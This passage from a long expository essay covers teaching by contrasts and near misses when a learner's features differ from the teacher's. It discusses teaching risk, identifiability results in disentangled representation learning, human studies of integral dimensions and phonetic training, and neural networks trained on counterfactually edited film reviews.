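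Haug and colleagues tested the model on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with a separate feature for each 2 by 2 block, 100 in all. They gave learners random matrices with between 1 and 100 rows. As the risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. Many learners with a fairly high risk still did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general". Learners performed better when distant rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones, because they could then do well by finding any good region, even a remote one.

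Adding random features lowers the risk slowly. With 100 teacher features and *n* random learner features, the average squared risk is 1 − *n*/100, so a learner with 50 still has a risk of about 0.71. Choosing features with TRGREEDY worked significantly better than adding them at random in all the experiments. In small grids with a few very good and very bad cells, TRGREEDY usually started with the features for those cells. Another method did slightly better by simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature, but it was much slower and required knowing how the learner learns.

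TRGREEDY only requires the teacher to know what information *A* discards. Even this may be hard to know, since Connell and Brady usually could not predict how their own program would describe a new image.

### The mug as a matrix

The following calculation applies Haug and colleagues' matrix to the mug and coaster. It is not a result from their paper, which does not cover near misses.

Suppose the person describes a scene by three yes-or-no features: whether the mug is on the coaster, whether it is upright, and whether it is red. The mug is empty, so it can lie on its side. Only the first feature matters, so *w* = (1, 0, 0). The table shows how the person and three robots describe four scenes. The first robot lacks the coaster feature. The second adds "on coaster" and "upright" into one number. The third has both their sum and their difference, "on coaster" minus "upright". All three robots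 have the redness feature.

| Scene | Person's features | Goal met? | Robot without coaster feature | Robot with sum only | Robot with sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red mug upright on coaster | 1, 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| red mug upright beside coaster | 0, 1, 1 | **no** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| red mug on its side on coaster | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
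| blue mug upright on coaster | 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Teaching risk | | | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

For the robot without the coaster feature, the first two scenes are identical but have different labels, and no later example can resolve this contradiction. The kernel consists of changes to "on coaster" alone, which is the direction of *w*, so the risk is 1.

The robot with only the sum does notice the near miss, because the sum falls from 2 to 1, but the sum falls just as much when the mug tips over on its coaster. The harmful and harmless changes look identical to the robot, so it can't learn any rule, however complicated, that distinguishes them. The kernel consists of changes that raise "on coaster" and lower "upright" by the same amount. Its unit vector is (1, −1, 0)/√2, so the risk is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

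The robot with the sum and the difference has all of the person's information. Half the sum plus half the difference equals "on coaster", so the robot can represent the goal exactly, and the risk is 0. However, the near miss lowers both the sum and the difference by 1. If the robot follows Winston's strategy and attributes the near miss to a single feature, it will be wrong whichever one it picks. If it picks the sum, it will penalise a mug on its side. Picking the difference is worse, because tipping over a mug on the coaster *raises* the difference from 0 to 1, so the robot would put the mug on the coaster and knock it over.

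More contrasts solve this problem. Let the robot's weights for the sum, the difference and redness be *a*, *b* and *c*. Taking the mug off the coaster lowers the reward by 1, so *a* + *b* = 1. Tipping it over leaves the reward unchanged, so *a* = *b*. Changing its colour also leaves the reward unchanged, so *c* = 0. These three contrasts give the correct weights of ½, ½ and 0, provided the robot fits all the weights together rather than committing to one feature after the first contrast.

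However, a robot that split the credit equally between the two changed features would learn the right rule from the near miss alone, because the sum and the difference happen to be orthogonal combinations of "on coaster" and "upright". If the second feature were "on coaster" minus *twice* "upright", the near miss would still lower both of the robot's features by 1, but splitting the credit equally would produce a rule that scores a mug on its side above an upright one. So a learner that divides credit can sometimes do without the teacher's exact features, but its features must still be suitably related to the teacher's.

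A learner that looks for the one feature responsible can learn in one step only if it has the same features as the teacher. It can still learn more slowly with different features, as long as they carry the same information. Teaching risk measures whether the learner's features carry that information, which is why it is 0 for a robot that could learn to knock mugs over.

### Features that the teacher does not have

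In the model of Haug and colleagues, everything the learner sees comes from the teacher's features, so the learner can't have a feature that the teacher lacks. We can include such a feature by adding it to the teacher's list with a true weight of zero. Suppose the robot has all three of the person's features and also registers whether any cork is visible. The risk is 0 because the robot sees everything that matters.

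Moving the mug onto the coaster changes "on coaster" from 0 to 1 and "cork visible" from 1 to 0. If their weights are *a* and *b*, the lesson requires only that *a* − *b* = 1. The intended weights, 1 and 0, fit this, but so do 0 and −1, which give full credit for covering the cork with a newspaper. Splitting the credit equally gives ½ and −½, and covering the cork then earns half the reward. More photographs do not help the learner choose between these weights as long as the two features always change together.

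Each contrast places one condition on the learner's weights. A learner with 1,000 features needs 1,000 independent contrasts to determine all its weights, but a human teacher who uses three features might reasonably stop after three contrasts. At least 997 directions in weight space would then remain unconstrained, and the learner's own preferences would determine its weights along them. A preference for small weights or few features may lead to a sensible rule, but the lesson doesn't guarantee one.

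### Learning the factors themselves

So far the learner's features have been fixed unless the teacher added one directly. The main objection is that a learner could use contrasts to revise its features. Researchers who study *disentanglement* work on a closely related problem. They assume that a few *factors*, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image, and ask whether a learner that sees only the images can recover each factor separately.

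Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general if the learner sees only separate, unlabelled images. The idea is easiest to see with two independent, normally distributed factors, which form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the cloud looks exactly the same, but the new coordinates are, up to scale, the sum and difference of the original two, so each mixes both factors.

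A process that used the rotated factors and rotated them back before drawing each image would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so even unlimited data could not show which factors were the real ones. For other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normally distributed one, rotates, and then converts back. The theorem requires independent factors with continuous values, so it does not cover yes-or-no features. But if the mug's distance from the coaster and its angle of tilt varied independently, no collection of unlabelled photographs could rule out a learner that mixed them completely.

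Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength (how strongly training pushed towards separation) together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to tell the good models from the bad ones without labels.

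Learning without labels could still succeed on real images despite the theorem, because those images may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the true factors. The need for a suitable bias resembles Quine's argument that learners need an inborn sense of which qualities are similar, though here the bias must also suit the data.

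### What pairs can add

The situation changes if the images come in pairs that differ in only a few factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody says which ones changed. They make several assumptions:

- The factors are independent and continuous.
- The image determines the factors, and the relation between them is smooth in both directions.
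- The learner has unlimited pairs and knows *how many* factors change in each.
- The set of unchanged factors varies from pair to pair, in such a way that every factor is sometimes the only one that two of these sets have in common.

The learner then recovers each factor separately, though in an unknown order and on an unknown scale.

The proof starts with pairs in which the same factors always stay fixed. In a candidate set of features, the right number must stay exactly the same across each pair and the rest must change. If a feature that is supposed to stay the same depended even slightly on a changing factor, it would change too. This separates the fixed factors from the changing ones, but the factors within each group may still be mixed. Other pairs divide the factors differently, and the overlaps between groups isolate the factors one by one. For example, if position and tilt stay fixed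 in some pairs, and position and colour in others, the overlap isolates position.

When only one factor changes per pair and there are more than three factors, any two of the unchanged sets share at least two factors, so the condition about overlaps cannot hold as written. But the first part of the proof already isolates the changed factor, because it is the only one in the changed group.

In practice the learner does not know how many factors changed. For each pair, Locatello and colleagues' algorithm measures how much each learned feature differs between the two images. It then averages the values of the features that differ least, so that they are identical in both images. They trained 6,000 models with pairs and compared them with 9,000 trained without, on five sets of images that included photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained with pairs separated the factors better, and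 they did better when fewer factors changed. The factors in these images took discrete values, whereas the theorem assumes they vary continuously, so the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions.

In one of their comparisons, telling the algorithm which factor had changed generally improved the results on the robot images if exactly one had changed. But the results got worse if the algorithm was told about one change when there were others too. A teacher who presents a near miss and says "I changed only this" can therefore do harm if she has overlooked another change.

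Independence of the factors is a strong assumption, since mugs on coasters are probably upright more often than mugs elsewhere. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) removes it. In this paper's model, the factors can have any continuous distribution that covers all possible values, and an agent applies a fixed set of unknown shifts to them. The learner sees each scene before and after a shift. It looks for features in which each shift is the same for every scene, and it must also guess the size of each shift.

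Ahuja and colleagues show that if the shifts are varied enough, the learner's features must equal the true factors multiplied by an invertible matrix, plus a constant. The learner then has all the information, but possibly mixed, like the robot with the sum and the difference. Now suppose that each shift changes only one factor, and that the learner assumes this and so allows only one of its features to change. A shift in one factor changes the features in proportion to the matching column of the matrix, so each column can have only one non-zero entry. The matrix can therefore only reorder and rescale the factors. Under this assumption, the robot has to revise its features when the mug leaves the coaster, because both the sum and the difference change.

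A learner learns less from shifts that always move several factors together. If an agent always moves a ball horizontally and vertically at once, the learner can separate one ball from another but not the two directions. Shifting overlapping groups of factors helps the learner separate them, as in the earlier proof.

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on generated images of two to four balls and measured how closely each learned feature correlated with a true coordinate. When each shift moved one ball along one axis, the average correlations were between 0.975 and 0.994. When shifts changed two coordinates at once, the averages fell to 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for two, three and four balls. In one illustrated example, moving a ball to the right moves its predicted position half as far to the right and the other balls' predicted positions to the left. A mixture of exactly this form would produce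 the three lower correlations. Using more combinations of coordinates raised the correlations to between 0.86 and 0.93.

These results count against the strong claim that contrasts can never supply a feature, but they fit the weak claim well. In these models, a learner can start with mixed features and separate them using only unlabelled pairs. The pairs do not identify which feature the teacher is teaching or which direction counts as "more", but one labelled near miss could then provide this. The labelled lesson is quick because the learner has already separated the features, which took 10,000 training examples in Ahuja and colleagues' simplest experiments.

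The proofs also assume that the images contain the information the learner needs. No set of pairs will teach colour to a robot whose only sensor measures depth. The robot needs a new sensor, which is the remedy Haug and colleagues describe.

### Extensions since 2025

More recent work relaxes the requirement that few things change. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to the internal representations of language models. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three of the five concepts. The method describes the difference between the two texts' representations using as few changed concepts as possible.

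They assume that the language model represents concepts linearly, so a matrix maps changes in concepts to changes in activations. With a preference for few changes, their learner recovers the concepts up to order and scale, because mixing concepts together would make the average difference involve more features. Without that preference, it recovers them only up to an arbitrary invertible mixture. In the mug example, either taking the mug off the coaster or tipping it over changes one of the person's features but two of the robot's.

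The proof can work even if all but one of the varying concepts change in every pair, as long as different pairs keep different concepts fixed. Near misses are therefore not strictly necessary for learning features, though they are easier to interpret. Joshi and colleagues report that the method recovered concepts in several language data sets and models. The method cannot recover concepts that never change within a pair.

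Other extensions leave some mixing in place:

- *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) identifies individual factors from changes between distributions, together with the assumption that each factor affects only part of the observation.
- *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers which factors cause which, but each recovered factor may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.
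- *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) applies similar ideas to biological cells. It identifies the factors that respond to an intervention one by one, but those that do not respond only as a block.

The cell example illustrates a limit that applies to teaching too: contrasts are informative about the things that they change.

### Whose factors does the learner recover?

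The theorems guarantee recovery of the "true" factors, meaning the variables in the process that generated the data. In the image experiments, researchers defined these variables themselves and varied them to make the pairs, so it is not surprising that the recovered factors make sense to people.

A teacher who makes the pairs by changing one of her own features at a time may get a learner with the same features. If the pairs come from ordinary video instead, the learner will recover whatever changes separately in the video. Locatello and colleagues suggest learning from neighbouring frames of a moving robot arm, in which only some joint angles change. A person watching the arm may care whether the gripper is above the mug, which depends on several joints at once. A learner that had recovered every joint angle perfectly would have the information it needed, but a change in one of the person's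 features could be a change in several of the learner's.

*Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) similarly argues that the concepts people use in real tasks are often entangled or causally related, and that one concept can combine several generative factors. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) addresses this by guaranteeing recovery of only the concepts somebody wants, instead of every factor behind the data. This is closer to what a teacher needs, but somebody has to specify those concepts.

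Extra features remain a problem even when the teacher makes the pairs. Joshi and colleagues have to rule out concepts that always change together, because no method could tell such concepts apart using only the pairs. Visible cork and the mug's position always change together until somebody photographs the coaster covered with something else, which the teacher may have no reason to do.

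## Experiments with human learners

Mixed features are easy to write as rows of a matrix but harder to detect in a person. Psychologists test for them by checking whether someone can attend to one property of an object while ignoring another.

### Separable and integral dimensions

Two dimensions are *separable* if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as adults can with size and colour. They are *integral* if people cannot easily pull them apart, as with the brightness and saturation (vividness) of a colour, or the pitch and loudness of a tone. The psychologist Wendell Garner developed this distinction in the 1970s. It applies to pairs of dimensions, so the same dimension can be separable from one and integral with another. Hue, for example, is separable from size but integral with saturation (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021, *REFRESH*). Many pairs fall in between.

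Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015) list the standard tests of whether dimensions are integral or separable in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*. In one, participants sort items by one dimension as fast as they can while a second dimension varies. If the dimensions are integral, irrelevant variation in the second tends to slow people down, and variation that matches the first tends to speed them up. Separable dimensions tend to show neither effect.

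Another test uses similarity ratings. Suppose one square differs from a target by 1 unit of brightness, and another differs by 0.6 units of brightness and 0.6 units of saturation. If people add the differences, as they tend to with separable dimensions, the distances are 1 and 1.2, so the square with one difference is closer. Ratings for integral dimensions fit straight-line distance better. By that measure, the distances are 1 and about 0.85, so the square with two differences is closer. Straight-line distance also stays the same if we rotate the axes, so it doesn't treat a change along a single axis as special.

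The tests do not always give the same result. Blunden and colleagues note that some pairs of dimensions slow sorting in the first way without speeding it up in the second, and that many supposedly integral pairs fit a distance measure intermediate between the two just described. Sorting may also be slower simply because the condition with irrelevant variation usually has four items instead of two, which makes the items easier to confuse.

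### Rules on one dimension and on two

Near-miss teaching assumes that a rule about one feature is the easiest kind to learn. The evidence Sanborn and colleagues review supports this for separable dimensions. In one experiment, participants found a one-dimension rule easier than a rule combining both dimensions, even though the categories lay further apart under the combined rule, which should have made it easier for a learner who went by overall similarity. With integral dimensions, such as brightness and saturation, the advantage reverses. A teacher who varies only brightness because it seems simplest may be setting a harder task than one who varies both together.

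In a classic experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, participants learned to divide eight objects into two groups of four. As in Miller's weather, the objects differed in three yes-or-no features. Some rules depended on a single feature, "match" rules depended on whether two features had the same value, and others involved all three features, such as whether an object had at least two of them. People learned the single-feature rules fastest and the match rules next, ahead of nearly all the three-feature rules. A learner who relied on overall similarity would have found the match rules harder than most of the three-feature rules.

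In the ordinary weather vocabulary, "rainy" is a single-feature rule and "Minnesotan" is a match rule, and in Miller's, it is the other way round. How quickly people learn each rule is therefore evidence about which vocabulary they use, and it supports Quine's view that people do not treat all logically possible features alike.

This evidence also has limits. Match rules are no easier than the "at least two" rule when the dimensions are integral. One study of shape, size and colour, which are all separable, found that match rules had a reliable advantage only when they related size to colour.

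Sanborn and colleagues report that three-year-olds struggled with single-feature rules but learned the "at least two" rule as well as adults did. Five- and eight-year-olds learned single-feature rules as well as adults. This fits Minsky and Papert's view that a child has to acquire and organise certain descriptions before a teacher can use them in a lesson. A three-year-old may see all of the teacher's features but be unable to use one of them alone.

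### Hard to isolate but not arbitrary

Foard and Kemler tested whether people find brightness and saturation easier to use than other pairs of colour axes. They rotated the axes by 45 degrees, which gives combinations like the sum and difference in the mug example. *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* (Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 2025) reports that people found it easier to classify coloured squares by brightness or by saturation than by either of the rotated dimensions, even though brightness and saturation are hard to isolate. If people saw a colour as an unanalysed whole, neither pair of axes would be easier to use.

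The traditional explanation is that people first see the whole colour and then, with time and effort, analyse it into dimensions. Edmunds and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that people register the dimensions first and quickly combine them. If so, people who see a colour very briefly should be more likely to rely on a single dimension, because they have less time to combine it with the other.

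Participants saw three red squares in a row and chose the odd one out. In a typical trial, squares A and B had the same brightness but very different saturation, while B and C differed slightly in both. For anyone who thinks in terms of brightness and saturation, A and B differ in only one feature, but people who see the squares for long enough usually group B and C together.

A single choice can be consistent with both overall similarity and reliance on one dimension, so Edmunds and colleagues looked at patterns across trials. In their first experiment, 46 students saw the squares for either 0.1 or 2 seconds. The researchers then classified each student by the strategy that best fitted all their choices. For nearly everyone in both groups, that strategy was overall similarity, and the shorter time made no detectable difference.

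They then divided each student's choices into blocks of eight trials. Reliance on a single dimension best fit the choices in 11.9% of blocks after the brief look and 1.8% after the longer one. Because they had not planned this analysis, they repeated the experiment with 50 more students and found a similar difference, 14.2% against 1.2%.

These results favour the newer account, although overall similarity still fitted at least 85% of the blocks with brief glimpses. They offer limited encouragement for near-miss teaching. Someone who always goes by brightness will miss a lesson about saturation. To follow near misses, a learner has to notice whichever dimension stayed the same, and this strategy gave the best fit in less than 1% of blocks in every condition. However, the participants received no labels or feedback, so they had little reason to look for exact matches.

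### "Rock" and "lock"

Language teachers often use *minimal pairs*, words that differ in a single sound, such as "rock" and "lock". For a student learning which word means a stone, "lock" is a near miss. But many Japanese speakers have trouble hearing the difference.

English speakers rely most on the third formant, the third-lowest resonance of the vocal tract, to tell the two sounds apart. Leung, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Examining Speech Perception–Production Relationships Through Tone Perception and Production Learning*, explain that Japanese listeners tend to hear both sounds as the same Japanese consonant. These listeners rely more on other cues, including the second formant and the length of the transition from the consonant to the vowel. In 2003, Iverson and colleagues compared Japanese, German and American adults and found that the Japanese listeners were most sensitive to the second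 formant, which does not separate the two English sounds.

One explanation is that people learn as children which differences matter in their own language. *High variability phonetic training in adaptive adverse conditions* summarises Patricia Kuhl's theory that the sound categories of a person's native language act like magnets, making nearby sounds seem more alike. This would make the third formant a faint feature for a Japanese listener, in the sense of Haug and colleagues' model, though not a missing one.

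The listener also hears variation that the teacher does not control. Nobody can say "rock" and then "lock" while changing only the third formant. The second formant and the timing vary from one utterance to the next, and a learner who is more sensitive to these than to the third formant may associate them with the two words.

Early training relied on contrast and feedback. Strange and Dittmann (1984) used a computer to generate a series of sounds ranging from "rock" to "lock". Japanese listeners judged whether two sounds were the same and immediately learned whether they were right. According to *High or low?*, which compares training methods for adults and children, the listeners improved on these sounds and on a new synthetic series from "rake" to "lake", but not on natural recordings of minimal pairs. All the training sounds had the same synthetic voice, so listeners could have improved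 by using cues that were reliable only in that voice.

Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) instead used natural recordings of several speakers saying a variety of words. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* reports that their listeners' improvement carried over to new speakers and new words. In a later study that also used varied training, the improvement lasted at least three months. *Embodied Speech*, a 2026 review, lists this approach among the most common ways of teaching foreign sounds in the laboratory.

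Varying the examples makes sense as a way to deal with extra features. If the speaker's voice and the neighbouring sounds keep changing while the labels depend on the third formant, fewer irrelevant cues will fit all the labels. The usual advice about near misses is the opposite, to keep everything else fixed. That works when the teacher can identify and control what the learner notices, but variation can work even when she cannot.

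However, the early studies do not prove that variety made the difference, since Logan and colleagues also changed from synthetic to natural speech. In *Individual aptitude in Mandarin lexical tone perception predicts effectiveness of high-variability training*, Sadakata and McQueen (2014) trained 45 Dutch speakers on Mandarin tones for five days, with three levels of variety, and concluded that the benefit of variety can depend on the listener's aptitude.

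In 2002, McCandliss and colleagues tested how exaggerated differences and feedback affected Japanese adults learning to identify English words such as "rock" and "lock". Some participants started with exaggerated differences, which became smaller as they succeeded, while others heard difficult pairs throughout. Half of each group received feedback. Without feedback, the participants who started with exaggerated differences improved, but the others improved little or not at all. With feedback, both groups improved.

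Contrast alone was therefore not enough when the listeners could barely hear it. Exaggeration probably helps by making the intended difference larger than the accidental ones. A teacher who looks for the smallest change that turns a positive example into a negative one may choose a change that the learner cannot pick out.

The choice of contrasts also matters. Nishi and Kewley-Port trained Japanese learners for more than 13 hours, either on nine English vowels or on only the three they found hardest. Learners trained on nine vowels improved on all of them, but those trained on three improved only on those three.

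### Removing the wrong cue

If a teacher knows which cue is misleading the learner, she can remove it. English vowels such as those in "hood" and "who'd" differ in both formants and length, and native Chinese speakers rely on length more than native English speakers do. In *Shifting Perceptual Weights in L2 Vowel Identification after Training*, Hu, Mi and colleagues (2016) cut recordings of English vowels to the same length so that listeners could not use this cue.

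Seventeen Chinese students trained on five vowels from six speakers for an hour a day over six days. Each student identified 5,400 vowels and received feedback every time. A control group of 17 students spent the same time watching the sitcom *Friends* without subtitles and answering questions about it.

The researchers measured how much the students relied on length by comparing their scores on vowels of natural length and vowels of equal length. Before training, the trained group scored about 15 percentage points higher on the vowels of natural length. After training the gap had disappeared, and three months later it was less than two points and not statistically significant. In the control group it stayed between 10 and 12 points.

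It is less clear that the students learned to use formants instead. After training, those who were better at detecting small changes in a formant also identified vowels better, but this relationship had disappeared three months later. The trained students improved by 33% overall and the controls by 23%, and the difference between their improvements on the trained vowels was not statistically significant. The trained students did perform better than the controls with a new speaker. Judging by its statistics, the main analysis appears to have included only 28 of the 34 students, which makes small differences harder to detect.

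The experiment also had no group that received the same training with vowels of natural length. It therefore shows that the whole programme reduced reliance on length more than watching television did. It does not isolate the effect of making the lengths equal, because the trained students also had feedback and thousands of practice trials.

Less controlled learning can also change which cues people use. Leung and colleagues followed Indonesian beginners through four to six weeks of learning Mandarin. The learners made more use of pitch slope, the main cue to Mandarin tones. Their use of average pitch, a less informative cue, did not increase in the same way when they were listening.

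### Changing the mismatch directly

Speech researchers have to work with whatever mismatch a person's native language has produced. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) instead created mismatches of different sizes and measured their effects. They studied *representational alignment*, which is how closely two agents' internal descriptions of the same items agree.

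In one experiment, a computer program taught 480 people to divide a grid of items into categories. The items were either the blank cells of a 6 by 6 grid or stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by their features on a 7 by 7 grid. Each category occupied either one quarter of the grid or one column.

The program had the category label of every item and revealed one labelled example from each category. It chose an example near the middle of the category on its own grid, on the assumption that the learner would give every other item the label of the nearest example. But the researchers had shuffled some of the items on the program's grid, so an item in the middle of a category on that grid could be at the edge of the category for the person. They used six degrees of shuffling and tested 20 people in each of the 24 conditions.

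As in Miller's example, the two could tell all the same items apart but differed on which ones were close together. People generally labelled more items correctly when their grid was more like the program's.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also concluded that alignment can make up for a lack of knowledge. They estimated that a teacher with no errors but an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. A less accurate teacher could therefore do better than an error-free one whose grid was very different from the learner's.

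The researchers simulated teacher errors after the experiment by changing some of the correct answers at random and marking people's responses again, so no participant had an inaccurate teacher. If there are four categories and each wrong label is equally likely, an error rate of 40% turns a score of 80% into about 51%. This method shows how much accuracy a poorly aligned teacher can lose before a well-aligned but mistaken one matches it. It does not show how people respond to a teacher's mistakes, or how those mistakes would affect the choice of examples. In separate simulations with artificial learners, errors did affect that choice, and the researchers found a similar trade-off.

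The results were less clear when each category was a column. Greater alignment did not reliably help at the higher levels. The correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank cells, and the second was not statistically significant with only six levels.

If the program labels a row of six cells across the middle of the blank grid, anyone who gives each cell the label of the nearest example will fill in all the columns correctly. But several participants divided the grid into other patterns, and Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people strongly expect categories not to be columns. Sharing the teacher's grid was not enough for these participants, because the program's choice of examples also required them to generalise in a particular way.

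In these lessons, the program gave one positive example of each category. It did not use near misses and never showed a pair that differed in a single feature. The experiment supports the more general idea that good examples for one way of describing the items can be poor examples for another, but it does not measure how quickly people learn from a contrast.

The teacher may not need to share the learner's description if it knows what that description is. In further simulations, a program that chose its examples to suit a single artificial student did as well as a fully aligned teacher. Its advantage fell quickly as it taught more students with different grids at once. This is consistent with Barnwell's defining a near miss relative to the learner's current model, but also suggests that one set of near misses may not suit a whole class.

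### Can people create the missing feature?

The experiments so far mostly concern which existing features people use. In *The development of features in object concepts*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argued that people also create new features when they need them to tell categories apart. They thought researchers had underestimated this by using simple objects with obvious features, such as white squares, which the experimenter and participants already described in the same way.

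One experiment used drawings of "Martian cells" with irregular blobs inside. Every cell in category X contained a particular blob, *x*, and every cell in category Y contained another, *y*. Cells in category XY contained both blobs joined together. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, while the other learned XY first.

Both groups learned to classify all three kinds of cell, so they must have noticed both *x* and *y*. The researchers then showed them cells in which the two blobs were present but apart. People who had started with categories X and Y put these cells in XY, while those who had started with XY put them in X or Y. The first group seemed to see XY as a combination of two features, while the second seemed to have learned the joined shape as a single feature.

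If a teacher now pulls the two blobs apart and says "not XY", the second group should see that the shape has disappeared, but the first group's two features haven't changed, so they can't explain the label. The same pair of cells could work as a near miss for one group and confuse the other, even though both have learned the same three categories. Young and colleagues' program could avoid such order effects because its features were fixed from the start.

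Schyns and colleagues admit that it is hard to show that a feature is new, because someone who lacks a feature behaves the same way as someone who has it but gives it no weight. They argue that reweighting is an unlikely explanation here, since both groups had to use *x* and *y* and still saw the combined shape differently.

Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, replied that the important question is what a "new" feature is made from. It must be computable from what the visual system already detects, or the system could never detect it. It might be a complicated combination of existing features, which artificial neural networks routinely learn. The most interesting possibility is an abstract property such as being square, which no list of particular patterns on the retina defines. Hummel and Kellman knew of no one who had shown how people discover such properties.

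The joined blobs are less abstract. Like "arch" in Winston's program, they combine things the learner could already recognise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the claim that contrasts can never supply a new *ingredient*, but stronger evidence that learners can build different features from the same ingredients.

Other experiments test whether people can separate a mixed feature, as the learners in the identification theorems do. Blunden and colleagues describe a study by Goldstone and Steyvers, who blended four faces to create two dimensions with no obvious names. Participants learned to divide the faces along one dimension and ignore the other. They then learned a new rule, based either on the ignored dimension or on a 45-degree mixture of the two. They did better with the ignored dimension, which suggests that the first lesson had taught them to separate both dimensions.

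This does not happen with every kind of image. One study of abstract blobs did not find it, but another did when training began with easy cases and gradually moved towards the category boundary. As with exaggerated speech sounds, near misses may work better later in the lesson, once people have begun to separate the relevant feature. It is also unclear how much people mix the face dimensions before training. Blunden and colleagues tested 16 people on similar faces and found that some combined the two dimensions into a single judgement, while others processed them separately.

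An existing feature can also remove the need for a new one. In a commentary on the article by Schyns and colleagues, Huettel and Lockhead imagined colouring half of the Martian cells blue and half white. People might then sort them by colour and ignore the blobs. Similarly, a learner who can explain a teacher's labels by an extra feature has little reason to develop the one the teacher meant.

In another published comment, French and Weaver accepted that the participants had learned new features but doubted that adults often need to. They compared features to the sounds of a language. An adult English speaker already has all the sounds needed for thousands of unfamiliar English words. In their view, the strangeness of the Martian stimuli shows how hard it is to find everyday objects for which adults lack the features. They thought new features would be more common in abstract fields such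 as chess and mathematics.

They also gave two examples of adults who do lack the right features: an English speaker learning to hear Mandarin tones and a beginner learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They wrote that learning in such cases is "often slow, difficult, and even painful". An expert could show the beginner two mushrooms that to her differ in only one respect, but he would probably need to see many more before he could recognise that difference in the woods.

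## Experiments with neural networks on minimal pairs

Telling a missing feature from an unused one is as hard from a neural network's answers as from a person's, but researchers have more ways to investigate a network. They can retrain it on other data, replace one of its parts, or search for the feature in the numbers it computes.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and combines the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output agrees with the labels. Hidden layers are the layers between the input and the output, and a *deep* network has several.

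### Rectangles and faces

People learn a rule about one separable dimension faster than a rule that combines two. In 1993 John Kruschke reported that a network with a single hidden layer learned both kinds equally easily, which suggested that such networks were poor models of human attention. *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (Hanson, Caglar and Hanson, 2018) repeated his comparison and added a deeper network.

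The first stimuli were eight rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line segment inside. One rule divided them by a single property, and the other divided them along a diagonal, so the learner had to use both height and position. The shallow network again learned both rules at the same rate. A network with an extra layer of three units learned the single-property rule faster than the diagonal one, as people did. But it learned much more slowly than people and stayed near chance for a long time before improving.

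This result provides little evidence about whether networks have the same features as people, because the researchers supplied the features. They encoded each rectangle as eight on-off inputs, four for height and four for position. If the inputs had instead coded height plus position and height minus position, the diagonal rule would have been the one-dimension rule, and a rule about height alone would have needed both dimensions. The experiment suggests that a deep network that starts with the teacher's feature vocabulary can also share the human preference for rules that use only one feature.

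Hanson and colleagues then used computer-generated faces and gave the networks only the pixels. Here even the shallow network learned the supposedly one-dimension task faster. In this task, the learner had to separate ten variations on one face from ten variations on another, while in the harder task each category contained variations on both faces. The faces within a category were therefore more alike in the easier task (an average correlation of 0.89, against 0.65), and the two categories were less alike. A learner that went by overall resemblance would also learn that task more easily, without attending to any single dimension.

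Hanson and colleagues also did not test one-dimension rules on integral dimensions, such as brightness and saturation. So the experiment cannot show whether networks have trouble with the same pairs of dimensions as people do.

### Changing a text just enough to flip its label

Language researchers have tried something closer to near-miss teaching on a large scale. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired people online to revise negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The editors had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

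To the editors, the two versions of a review differ only in whether the writer liked the film, but this difference did not correspond to any fixed set of words. Two editors worked on each review, and on average both changed only 25.5% of the places that either changed. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on 1,707 original reviews, their edited versions, or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of them: a simple model that uses only how often each word occurs, and BERT, a deep network that had already been trained on a large amount of text.

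| Training reviews | Word-count model, original reviews | Word-count model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| about 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

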